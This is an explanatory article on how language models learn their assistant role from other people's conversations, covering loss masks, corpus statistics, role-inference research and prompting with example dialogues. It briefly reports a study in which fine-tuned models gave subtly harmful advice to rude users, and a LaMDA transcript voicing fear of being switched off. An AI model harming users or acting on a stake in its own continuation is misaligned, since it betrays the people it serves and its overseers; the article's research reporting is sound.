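# What language models learn about their own role from other people's conversations

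## What does it mean to learn from a conversation without being part of it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people mostly use them by typing questions, which the model answers in the voice of a helpful AI assistant. Before being used this way, the model learned to predict a vast amount of text in which nobody was talking to it, including arguments between forum users, quarrels between characters in novels, and journalists' interviews with ministers. Conversations like these, between speakers other than the model, are third-party conversations.

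Other people's conversations all show how one speaker answers another, and some describe what AI systems are like. Hardly any of them address the model, so it is not obvious what they can teach it about its own role. The possible sources of that role depend on how the training works.

### From text to assistant

Language models process text as tokens, which are pieces about the size of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, the software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training uses existing text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that came next in that text gets a higher probability.

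Pretraining, the first and largest phase, uses web pages, books, code and archives. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that one open model, Olmo 3 7B, was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, another 150 billion in "mid-training" on more specialised text, and 45 billion in everything afterwards. That last phase, which makes the model an assistant, accounts for less than one per cent of the tokens.

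Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text whether or not the text was a question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France, which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, explains that questions often come after questions in the training data. Lambert also shows real output from Llama 3.1 405B, a base model that was given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, moved on to the governor of Florida and John McCain, and ended with encyclopedia boilerplate about the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later training phases, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. The base model had not malfunctioned, since web pages run on in the same way.

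Post-training covers all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example dialogues, written by people or (more often now) by other models, and train the model to produce the assistant's replies. They wrap each message in a chat template, a set of special markers that show where a user's turn ends and an assistant's turn begins. Many templates also have a "system" label for standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, stresses that the model is still continuing a sequence of tokens. If the programmer leaves off the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

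Preference optimisation comes next in many recipes. Here the training data holds two replies to the same conversation, one preferred and one not, and training makes the preferred reply likelier relative to the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to score replies the way human judges would, and the language model then trains against those scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model. For a conversation x, a chosen reply c and a rejected reply r, its loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

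L = −log σ( β log [p(c | x) / p₀(c | x)] − β log [p(r | x) / p₀(r | x)] )

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under a frozen reference model, usually the same model before this stage, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a setting that controls how far the model may drift from the reference. The loss falls when the chosen reply gains on the rejected one. Lambert notes a quirk: in practice both replies can become less likely, with the rejected one falling faster. Either way, both replies are the assistant's. Nothing in the formula rewards a good guess at what the user will say.

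Developers also increasingly train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Token counts can understate the amount of post-training. By Lambert's figures, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 took 147,000 hours of processor time, about five per cent of the 2.8 million hours used to pretrain its base model.

### One exchange, counted twice

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning share nearly the same loss. What separates them, apart from the data, is the loss mask, the rule for which tokens the model must learn to predict:

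L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gave it based on all the earlier tokens, and mₜ is 1 if the token counts as a target and 0 otherwise. A target token adds almost nothing to the loss when its probability was close to 1, and adds more the lower that probability was.

In a short exchange, Ana asks, "Is it raining?" and Ben writes back, "Yes, heavily." On a forum page, each message follows its author's name. In a chat example, the template's markers replace the names, so Ana becomes the user and Ben the assistant. The probabilities below are invented and, for simplicity, are the same in both formats.

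| Token | Probability | −log p | mₜ, forum page | mₜ, chat example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's name, or the user marker | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Is | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1 | 0 |
| it | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1 | 0 |
| raining | 0.02 | 3.91 | 1 | 0 |
| ? | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's name, or the assistant marker | 0.10 | 2.30 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| heavily | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1 | 1 |
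| . | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1 | 1 |
| **Loss** | | | **20.48** | **4.83** |

On the forum page the model can lower its loss by getting better at Ana or better at Ben, and as it happens there is more to gain from Ana, whose name and question contribute 13.35 of the 20.48. In the chat example her words contribute nothing. The whole loss of 4.83 comes from the reply. (A real chat example usually has one more target, the marker that closes the reply, since a model that never learned to produce it would not know where to stop. Developers also tend to divide the loss by the number of targets, which gives 2.05 and 1.21.)

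In the chat example, Ana's question still affects what the model learns. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), which sets out both losses for a new model design, states that tokens with a zero in the mask still update the model's state, and that the learning signal from the reply flows back through them. So the model learns to use the question, even though it isn't trained to predict it.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict both Ana's words and Ben's, and the loss doesn't mark either speaker as the one the model should be, so the model has no role of its own in the conversation. Supervised fine-tuning gives it one by training it to produce only the assistant's words, across a great many dialogues with all sorts of users.

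Leaving the user's words out of the training loss is a convention, and developers vary it. Lambert explains that in long dialogues, some count every assistant turn and others only the last. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a training tool, lists "assistant messages only" as an option to switch on. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) put its reasoning examples into a chat template but applied no mask, so the model saw labelled roles and still had to predict the words in all of them.

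The usual mask, which gives the user's words a weight of zero and the reply a weight of one, is not clearly the best. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, made these weights adjustable and trained 525 models. The usual setting was not the best in any of their 15 pairings of model and dataset, and full weight on every token, as in pretraining, was best in only one. Giving the user's words some weight and the reply somewhat less than full weight tended to work better. Surprisingly, training on the prompts alone often made a base model better at following instructions, presumably because a request carries a good deal of information about what a suitable answer looks like. These scores measure task performance, though, and don't show which speaker the model writes as. Training for one role can also affect how a model predicts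 the other. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that the assistant's preference for harmless tasks also influences what a model predicts the user will say.

### What "role" can mean

A model's "role" covers three things that training can settle separately. Suppose a page contains a parent's question about a child's fever, and then a new message begins. The first is whose turn it is, the parent's again or that of someone answering. The second is what kind of being the answerer is, perhaps a nurse, another parent or a chatbot. The third is how that speaker is expected to act, for instance whether to suggest a dose or say "see a doctor". The model has to estimate all three from the text so far, which is called role inference.

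A chat template marks the turns in a conversation and does little else. In the Mistral-7B-Instruct format, which Hugging Face gives as an example, markers enclose the user's messages and the reply follows without a label. The markers don't indicate whether a person or a machine is answering, so the model has to get that from its training or from the rest of the conversation.

A model could learn from humans how an assistant behaves without learning from them what an assistant is. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) looked for the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to acting as an assistant, then steered base models along it while they completed descriptions of themselves. The base models tended to write as helpful humans. This suggests that models learn much of the helpful manner before post-training, when they associate it with people, and only later associate it with being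 an AI.

Šekrst writes that post-training changes "which side of a depiction the model writes from". A base model can write a story in which a chatbot answers a question. After post-training, the model answers the question itself, though the words might be identical.

### Who is talking in the text

Most third-party conversation is between people, so the one who answers is human. It shows how to explain something, refuse, console a friend or pick a fight.

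A smaller part of the conversations in training data is people talking to other chatbots, in chats that users have posted online. A machine does the answering in these chats, but it follows another developer's rules. The date of a corpus affects how many such chats it contains. Šekrst compares models trained on the Pile, which was assembled before assistant transcripts were widely available, with models trained on Dolma, which contains such transcripts. Finding out which phrases appear in each corpus requires a separate count.

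Such transcripts can be hard to tell apart from post-training data. According to Lambert, the example dialogues for Tülu 3 came mainly from models such as GPT-4o. *Olmo 3* (2025) includes a sample of these dialogues in mid-training, with blank lines between messages instead of template markers. In that form, a dialogue looks much like any other record of a stranger talking to someone else's assistant.

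Training data also includes people talking about AI, in news reports, research papers and science fiction. Such text can state directly what an AI is and how it behaves, even when it contains no conversation to copy. For this reason, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) worry about fiction in *The Persona Selection Model*, because an assistant that learns it is an AI may draw on the Terminator or HAL 9000. A novel with a talking robot is hard to categorize because it both describes an AI and gives it dialogue.

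### Imitation and instruction

A model could learn how to behave from any of this text by imitation, from what speakers do, or by instruction, from what it is told or rewarded to do. Preference optimisation and a system message requiring brief answers are clear cases of instruction. Supervised fine-tuning is harder to classify. The model copies a demonstration, but a developer chose that demonstration and placed it in the model's own role, so it also works as an instruction. Pretraining text also contains statements about how AI systems ought to behave, which are closer to instruction than to imitation.

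Learning to predict a speaker is also a good deal less than taking after one. Marks and colleagues compare a pretrained model to an author who has to understand each character in a story. Predicting a forum thread, they argue, means simulating the participants, including their goals and temperaments. The result is a large stock of personas, kinds of speaker that the model can write as. An author who writes a convincing bully need not be one, and a model that predicts angry posters well may never write angrily when a user asks it for help. Marks and colleagues therefore keep the model apart from the Assistant, the character whose replies it produces in assistant turns. (They go on to propose that post-training mostly selects and refines one persona from the stock.)

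The difference between imitation and instruction matters most in situations that post-training doesn't cover. No set of examples includes everything users will say, so developers have to predict how the Assistant will respond to the rest. For example, a user might wrongly tell the Assistant that it has made a mistake. People in forum threads often refuse to back down when they are challenged. If the Assistant imitates them, it will also refuse, and a developer who wants to predict its behaviour should study the people in the corpus. If rewards for agreeable replies have overridden that habit, the Assistant will concede, and the developer should study the post-training data instead. When both sources would lead to the same behaviour, such as thanking someone for a compliment, developers can't tell from that behaviour which one is responsible.

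*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports fine-tuning GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 on short stories with only human characters, some of whom gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. In ordinary chats, the Assistant then began giving such advice to rude users, although no training example showed the Assistant itself doing so. This result suggests imitation, but the loss mask, which determines which tokens the model is trained to predict, complicates that interpretation. In the main experiments, each story was the Assistant's reply to a user who had asked for one, so the model was trained to produce every word about the characters as the Assistant's own output.

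## What do the conversations in training data contain?

Developers used to assemble training data from named sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit, so the list of sources gave some idea of how much of it was conversation. Today most of the text comes from general web crawls. Of the 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens reported in *Olmo 3*, 76.1 per cent come from web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 13.6 per cent from academic PDFs and 6.9 per cent from computer code. *Olmo 3* lists no separate source for forums or chats, so most of the conversation in this corpus must be in the web pages. *SwaFlow* (2026), which describes a suite of experimental models from November 2026, uses the same mix in the same proportions.

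### Conversation on the web

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text into 24 formats. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and a small classifier trained on those labels classified the rest. Three of the formats consist mainly of people talking to one another. "Comment sections" includes discussion forums because the labelling model had trouble telling the two apart. "Q&A forums" covers sites such as Quora and Stack Exchange, and "audio transcripts" includes newspaper interviews.

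Wettig and colleagues also measured what remained after each of two common quality filters, which score pages and keep the best.

| Share of the corpus, per cent | Cleaned Common Crawl | After the FineWeb-Edu filter | After the DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Audio transcripts | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Q&A forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| **Together** | **11.6** | **7.3** | **20.1** |

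The share of conversation in training data therefore depends a good deal on the filter. FineWeb-Edu favours pages with educational value and discards much of the casual conversation. The DCLM filter selects text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, and this raised the share of conversations between people.

*Olmo 3* scored its web pages in a similar way. Its examples of good text included three sets of chats with assistants and one set of questions and answers from Reddit. Its developers sorted the pages by topic, not format, so the share of conversation in the final mix is unknown. If conversation made up between 11.6 and 20.1 per cent of the web pages, the model would have been trained on 0.5 to 0.9 trillion tokens of mostly human conversation, roughly 12 to 20 times the 45 billion tokens of its entire post-training.

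This rough estimate could be too high or too low. The classifier gives each page a single label, so a news article with thirty comments may count as news, and a page labelled "comment section" may include the article. Personal blogs, the largest format at 22.9 per cent, often include readers' replies. Creative writing, which includes novels and stories full of invented dialogue, makes up 1.9 per cent of the crawl and 5.4 per cent of what remains after the DCLM filter.

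### Chats with other assistants

Conversations between people and chatbots are much rarer. *Olmo 3* gives two reasons for keeping collections of chats out of pretraining. The collections are too small to make a difference among trillions of tokens, and they have an outsized effect on test scores, which makes it hard to judge the other sources. The chats are added in mid-training, where the Tülu 3 dialogues make up 1.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens. Another 5 per cent comes from FLAN, a collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions with answers. The previous generation, OLMo 2, followed a similar plan. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of FLAN in OLMo 2's mid-training data.

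Developers chose to include those chats. Others come in with the web crawl, and *Organize the Web* has no separate format for them. Šekrst looked for them in September 2026 by searching for stock phrases that assistants use.

Šekrst searched four collections. Two are pretraining corpora, the Pile (383 billion tokens) and version 1.7 of Dolma (2.6 trillion). The other two, from the post-training of OLMo 2, are the instruction mixture (about 0.65 billion tokens of example dialogues for supervised fine-tuning) and the preference mixture (about 0.53 billion tokens of chosen and rejected replies). The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

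| Phrase | Pile | Dolma | Instruction mixture | Preference mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| as an AI, I | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| I am an AI | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| I don't have access | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The phrase "As an AI language model" does not occur in the Pile. It occurs 742 times in Dolma, or once in every 3.5 billion tokens, and 1,737 times in the instruction mixture, which is about 4,000 times smaller than Dolma. If the phrase were as common in Dolma's assistant chats as it is in the instruction mixture, 742 occurrences would correspond to about 0.3 billion tokens of chat, or 0.01% of the corpus. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, but it would still be much smaller than the share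 of human conversation.

People and assistants differ in what they say they don't have. "I don't have time" is 96 times as common as "I don't have feelings" in the Pile and 125 times as common in Dolma, but in the instruction mixture "I don't have feelings" is more common. "I don't have access" is three to four times rarer than "I don't have time" in the pretraining corpora and seven to nine times more common in the post-training data.

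Šekrst also counted phrases that report what a machine said, such as "the chatbot replied" and "the AI responded". They occur 138 times in the Pile and 1,415 times in Dolma. Most of that tenfold difference comes from Dolma's larger size, since the rate per billion tokens rose only from 0.36 to 0.54. The rate for "the AI responded" barely changed, from 0.29 to 0.28, while the rate for phrases containing "chatbot" rose almost fourfold, from 0.07 to 0.26. A plausible explanation is that "the AI responded" comes largely from fiction, which had talking machines long before ChatGPT, and the "chatbot" phrases from news about real products.

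Reported speech of this kind occurs once in the two post-training mixtures combined. At Dolma's rate, a collection of their size would contain only about 0.6 occurrences, so Šekrst draws no conclusion from the low count.

### What the phrase counts leave open

A search for exact wording misses paraphrases, so a chatbot that wrote "I'm only a program" would not show up in the table.

The counts also do not identify the speaker. In Dolma, "as an AI language model" could come from a pasted chat, a journalist quoting one, or an unedited AI-generated product review. "I don't have feelings" is even more ambiguous, because the search also matches "I don't have feelings for him any more". The Pile, which predates the spread of assistants, contains the phrase about 900 times, so most of those sentences are presumably about people.

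Other limits come from the collections themselves. Dolma 1.7 is a substitute for OLMo 2's actual pretraining data, which was a different mix. The preference mixture includes rejected replies, so a high rate there shows that a phrase was common, but not whether training favoured it. Šekrst had to estimate the size of both post-training mixtures from their character counts. Other plausible estimates would put the 2,664 figure anywhere between 2,398 and 2,931, still far above 0.28.

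Counting a phrase also doesn't show what a model learns from it. A model might learn "as an AI language model" from 742 examples and still never use it unprompted, so Šekrst tested the models' behaviour as well.

### Chatbots trained on human talk

For a few years around 2020, developers built chatbots mainly from human conversation, so those systems give some idea of what models learn from such data alone. Microsoft's DialoGPT learned from Reddit threads and Google's Meena from public conversations on social media. Facebook's BlenderBot was pretrained on 1.5 billion examples of dialogue, then trained on smaller sets of conversations between paid crowdworkers, who often played an invented person described in a few lines of biography. The developers wanted these chatbots to sound human, and the paper on Meena had "human-like" in its title.

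People constantly mention things that only people do. Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, measured how often. They took about a hundred utterances from each of nine sources and showed each one to crowdworkers as a machine's reply to the line before it. In about half of the surveys the machine was a friendly humanoid robot, and in the rest it was a chatbot on a phone. The crowdworkers rated on a five-point scale whether the machine could say this truthfully. The word "truthfully" mattered because any chatbot can produce the sentence "that movie made me cry". An utterance passed if its mean and median ratings were both at least 3.

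About 20 per cent of the Reddit replies failed, as did about 30 per cent of the crowdworkers' small talk and about half of the one-sentence biographies that developers used to give chatbots a personality. Almost all the requests and replies about bookings passed. Surprisingly, so did about 90 per cent of the listener's lines in conversations where one person comforts another, apparently because much of what a good listener says requires no body or past.

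The sources also included BlenderBot's own replies, and about a third of those failed. With a hundred utterances per source, that is not meaningfully different from 30 per cent. But BlenderBot had clearly not learned to leave out human biographical details, which its training on human dialogue did not encourage it to do.

These ratings are noisy. More than half of the surveys failed the quality checks, and the most common kind of explanation for a low score was a nonsensical one. Whether raters pictured a robot or a phone made only a small difference. Gros and colleagues anticipate the objection that developers wanted such chatbots to seem human. They answer that about 70 per cent of the small talk passed, so a machine could have a friendly chat without making up a personal life.

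### Taking the other person's part

Chatbots of this generation also sometimes spoke in the user's role instead of their own. If a user mentioned being a software engineer, the chatbot was likely to say it was one too.

Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021), in *Am I Me or You?*, studied this with a version of BlenderBot trained further on data from the fantasy game LIGHT, which has about 8,500 dialogues between people playing assigned characters. Before each conversation, the model received both characters' names, a description of its own character and a description of the place. In one dialogue, it was supposed to play a guest who meets a thief in a barn, but it said that it was the thief and had come to steal. In another, it was supposed to play a kitchen helper asking a hunter for food, but it pleaded that it was "just a poor hunter trying to make a living".

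In both errors, the model gave the wrong word a higher probability than the right one, so chance in sampling doesn't explain them. It gave "thief" a probability of 0.39 and "guest" 0.23 in the first case, and "hunter" 0.39 and "helper" 0.12 in the second.

Shuster and colleagues relate the fault to two known weaknesses of language models: a tendency to repeat what is already in the text and a limited sensitivity to word order. The human conversations may also have contributed. On a forum, the person who answers a software engineer is often a software engineer too, so a model that predicts replies may learn that the two speakers tend to be alike.

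To find out how common the mistakes were, the researchers collected 100 conversations between crowdworkers and each version of the model. The crowdworkers marked every reply in which the model seemed to have the wrong identity. The original version made this mistake in 6.45 per cent of its replies, affecting 35.1 per cent of the conversations. Human players made it in 1.34 per cent of their lines, affecting about 5 per cent of conversations.

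Forgetting seemed a likely cause, because the original version could read only the last 128 tokens and soon could no longer read the description of its character. The researchers therefore built a version that could read 1,024 tokens, enough to hold the setting and the whole dialogue, but it made slightly more mistakes than the original.

Most of the other remedies relied on a separate classifier that predicts which character is speaking. Given the setting and the dialogue so far, it picked the right character out of 427 about 89 per cent of the time. Small clues could change its prediction. When a line in a scene between a sea witch and a mermaid began "Hey there Mermaid!", the classifier gave a very high probability that the sea witch was speaking. When the line named the sea witch instead, it predicted the mermaid.

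| Version of the model | Replies with the wrong identity | Conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.45% | 35.1% |
| Longer memory | 7.35% | 38.4% |
| Training penalty on the word most out of character | 7.13% | 39.4% |
| Extra training in naming the speaker | 10.00% | 49.0% |
| Classifier picks the best of several replies | 5.56% | 34.7% |
| Second look at the role, longer memory | 4.00% | 23.8% |
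| Second look at the role, and classifier picks | 2.23% | 14.7% |

The two changes to the training objective did not help. One penalised the model for words that the classifier attributed to the wrong character. The other trained the model to name the speaker, and it chose the right character out of 427 about 87 per cent of the time. It still took on the wrong identity in half of its conversations, so a model can evidently have the information about who is speaking and write as someone else.

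The more successful methods worked on each reply as the model wrote it. A "second look" means that the model processes the character names and descriptions again, separately from the dialogue, for every word it produces. In the best version, the classifier also chose among several finished replies. Together these steps cut the mistakes from 6.45 to 2.23 per cent of replies, which the paper reports as a reduction of "nearly 65%". (One passage gives the lower figure as 2.38 per cent, which would make the reduction 63 per cent.) Crowdworkers also found this version more engaging than the original, but it still got its identity wrong in about one conversation in seven, roughly three times as often as people did.

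### What changed in later systems

Some of this improved before today's assistants arrived. Gros and colleagues cite a test of LaMDA, a dialogue model that Google described in 2022, in which it played assigned roles, including Mount Everest, with about 90 per cent consistency. Yet LaMDA still produced human-sounding claims about itself. Šekrst recounts that in June 2022 a Google engineer published transcripts in which its replies described a deep fear of being switched off.

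Later assistants differ from these systems in what they have to infer. In LIGHT, the model got a new character for each conversation and had to work out from the text how that character would talk. An assistant keeps much the same role from one dialogue to the next, and that role includes being a machine, as the phrase counts for the instruction mixture show. Gros and colleagues had asked for something like this in 2022. They recommended that raters judge whether a reply is good for an AI chatbot, and that people who write the system's lines in example dialogues know they are playing a machine. (Assistants can still slip into the user's part, though under different conditions.)

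Telling a model that it is an AI did not solve the problem. Gros and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt that introduced it as a helpful AI assistant, followed by one of 40 human lines that had tended to draw poor replies. Raters judged about 17 per cent of the largest model's answers impossible for a machine, though with only 40 lines the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 25 per cent. Models with around 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, did no better than models with around one billion. OpenAI's models did better than GPT-Neo models of similar size. Gros and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI also trained its models to follow instructions.

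## How does a base model work out who it is supposed to be?

To continue a page where someone asks about a child's fever, a base model has to estimate whether a parent, a nurse or a chatbot is answering. Its only evidence is the text so far, including names, layout, spelling and tone.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) explain why training should favour a model that uses these clues. They define a persona as whatever stays the same in one speaker's writing across many documents, including traits, values and style. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have a single persona, because the way they adapt is predictable too. A model that can infer the persona from a document's opening lines will predict the rest better. Minder and colleagues hypothesise that this is why pretraining teaches models to simulate personas.

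### Averaging over possible speakers

Probability theory has a simple formula for a prediction that depends on an unknown speaker:

p(next | context) = Σᵣ p(r | context) × p(next | r, context)

The context is the text so far, and r stands for each possible role in turn. The first factor is the probability of that role given the context, and the second is the probability that a speaker in that role would continue in this way. The prediction is therefore an average of what all the possible speakers might write, weighted by how likely each speaker is.

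Bayes' rule gives the new weight of each role after a clue appears. It multiplies the role's prior, which is its probability before the clue, by the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing that clue if the role is the right one. It then rescales the results across all the roles so that they add up to 1. Each role's rescaled figure is its posterior.

Suppose a page contains a health question and, on the next line, the label "Assistant:". The answer could come from another forum user, an advice columnist or a chatbot. The numbers below are invented, and the two scenarios differ only in how common chatbots were in the training text.

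| Role | Likelihood of the label | Prior, chatbots common | Posterior | Prior, chatbots rare | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum peer | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1% | 0.6666 | 48% |
| Advice columnist | 0.002 | 0.3 | 1% | 0.3333 | 48% |
| Chatbot | 0.5 | 0.1 | 98% | 0.0001 | 4% |

In the first scenario, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.0006, 0.0006 and 0.05, so the probability of the chatbot is 0.05/0.0512, or about 98 per cent. In the second, the label makes the chatbot about 360 times as likely as before, but a human is still by far the better guess. A prior of 1 in 10,000 is plausible, because assistant chats make up about 0.01 per cent of Dolma according to the rough estimate from Šekrst's phrase counts, although a corpus-wide share is only a loose guide to what follows a health question.

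A base model's writing depends on how likely it considers the speaker to be a chatbot. Suppose chatbots open with "As an AI" one time in five and people never do. A model that is almost certain the speaker is a chatbot gives that opening a probability of about 20 per cent, while a model that puts the chance of a chatbot at 3.5 per cent gives it 0.7 per cent. The same prompt can therefore lead one base model to write as a machine and another to write as a person, depending on their training data.

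The formula holds for any text that has a speaker, so no experiment on a language model could refute it. It becomes a claim about models only if we also assume that the network contains something like the first factor and uses it when it generates text.

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested that assumption in a toy world where the right answer is known. Three kinds of author write equal shares of an encyclopedia, with one author per article. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions.

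Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them, without labelling who had written each article. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal activity at the fifth token with 98 per cent accuracy. The network also used this information. When Andreas started it from the average internal state for type A articles, it produced type A statements 89 per cent of the time.

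The network could write as any of the encyclopedia's authors, but as a whole it had no consistent opinions. About a third of its articles fitted type A, a third fitted type B, and the rest fitted only type O, in much the same proportions as the encyclopedia.

Something similar happens with real text. Andreas cites a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues in which a network learned to predict 82 million Amazon reviews without seeing the star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether a reviewer liked the product, and predicted positive or negative ratings with 92 per cent accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. But liking a product is a much simpler property than being a nurse or a chatbot.

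Andreas also points out that a model is not committed to any speaker at first but becomes committed to one as it writes. Suppose it has written "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then happens to sample "sentient". To continue plausibly, it has to predict what else a believer in sentient rutabagas would say. In the fever example, if the reply happens to begin "When my son had this", the probability that the speaker is a chatbot drops almost to zero, and the model will probably write the rest as a parent. Another run of the same prompt might produce a chatbot's reply from beginning to end.

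Real models do this less reliably than the toy network. In one of Andreas's samples from GPT-3, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also that their mother always made it for them as a child. A good estimate of the speaker also doesn't guarantee the right words. Shuster and colleagues found that the LIGHT model could usually name the speaker but still often wrote as someone else.

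### Characters without an actor

janus (2022), in *Simulators*, an influential essay by a pseudonymous researcher, compares a base model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a student taking an exam, but nobody concludes from a wrong answer that physics is bad at algebra. In the same way, janus separates the simulator, meaning the model, from the simulacra, the characters and situations in the text it generates. Knowledge, goals and opinions belong to the simulacra, and a different prompt produces different ones.

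Training has favoured realistic replies over true ones, so when a base model answers a question as a character who would get it wrong, its answer should be wrong too.

A common alternative is to think of the model as an actor whose one desire is to play roles well. janus objects that such an actor would be expected to have other desires too, such as steering the conversation towards text that is easy to predict. Pretraining doesn't encourage this, because it compares each prediction with existing text and the model's output never affects what comes next. The actor is therefore an extra hypothesis, and janus saw no evidence for it. Because this argument depends on how pretraining works, it doesn't necessarily apply to later training that rewards a model for what it writes.

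janus also gives an informal example of how specific the inferred author can be. In a comment collected in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus describes giving the base version of GPT-4 a prompt that never mentioned LessWrong, a forum known for its discussions of AI. The only authors to whom the model gave substantial probability were LessWrong commenters. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that a base model can recognise a small community from its writing.

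In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a model as playing a role but, unlike an actor who studies one character in advance, keeping open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far. They call this range a superposition and illustrate it with the game of twenty questions. If a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, then gives up and asks for the answer, the chatbot names something that fits all its earlier replies. Regenerating that last message may produce a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if the chatbot had settled on one at the start.

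In the formula, the superposition is the set of weights p(r | context), and each new message narrows it. A developer's description of the character, placed at the top of the conversation, is only the first piece of evidence. As the conversation grows, the user's messages and the model's own replies can outweigh that description, and the user may then be talking to a rather different character.

These accounts differ in strength. Andreas holds that networks represent properties of the speaker internally and that these representations shape the output. Shanahan and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether a model represents its simulacra, and offer their vocabulary as a way to describe behaviour. A game of twenty questions can support this weaker claim about behaviour, but researchers have to look inside the network to support Andreas's claim.

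### Fourteen conversations as evidence

If a base model infers its role from the text, a developer can supply text that makes the desired role likely. Askell, Bai and colleagues did this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), using base models of up to 52 billion parameters. They placed fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's message. In each one, a human talked with an assistant who was always polite, helpful and accurate. The model then continued the text after the assistant's label. Two of the researchers had written the conversations without trying hard to optimise them.

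The model was still predicting both speakers. If nothing stopped it, it would finish the assistant's reply and then write the human's next message. The software therefore treated the label "Human:" as the end of the reply and gave the real user a turn.

Askell and colleagues tested whether the models favoured the more helpful, honest or harmless reply in about 200 pairs. The conversations improved the scores, and larger models tended to do better with them. The conversations also reduced toxic language more in larger models when the models were continuing toxic text. The researchers attribute the effect of size to larger models being better at recognising the framing a prompt implies.

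Harmlessness scores also rose, although none of the fourteen conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. Role inference can explain the part of this rise that copying the examples can't, because people who are polite and careful in one conversation are less likely to help with a crime in the next. The examples made this kind of speaker more probable, and the model then reproduced the speaker's other habits, which it had learned in pretraining.

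The amount of evidence mattered, since crowdworkers seemed to prefer replies from models prompted with the full set of conversations to replies from models prompted with just one. The researchers left unprompted models out of the comparison because they would have been very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format.

Marks and colleagues describe this technique as conditioning in the probabilistic sense, because the model remains a predictor and the prompt changes which continuations are probable. The prompt supplies evidence about one document, while fine-tuning changes the model's predictions about documents in general. Askell and colleagues show the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts with near certainty that 64 comes next. A model fine-tuned on the list doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text, though it will continue the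 counting pattern once a sequence is under way.

Prompting and training can be combined. Askell and colleagues trained a model to make the same predictions without the conversations in its prompt as it made with them, a method they call context distillation. The resulting model behaved much like the prompted one on many tests, though crowdworkers chose the prompted one about 53 per cent of the time.

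Askell and colleagues expected prompting to be a limited way of making assistants. A prompt may only lead the model to imitate some blend of speakers in its training data, including their claims about themselves. A helpful travel agent can book a flight, so a model imitating one may imply that it can too. An honest assistant would have to describe its own abilities, and the abilities of helpful people are a poor guide to them.

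### How fast the evidence adds up

The invented example predicts that the chatbot's probability will follow an S-shaped curve as sample dialogues are added. If it starts at 4 per cent and each dialogue multiplies the odds in its favour by ten, one dialogue raises the probability to 27 per cent, a second to 79 and a third to 97, leaving little room for further increase. With a lower starting point, the first few dialogues would have almost no visible effect.

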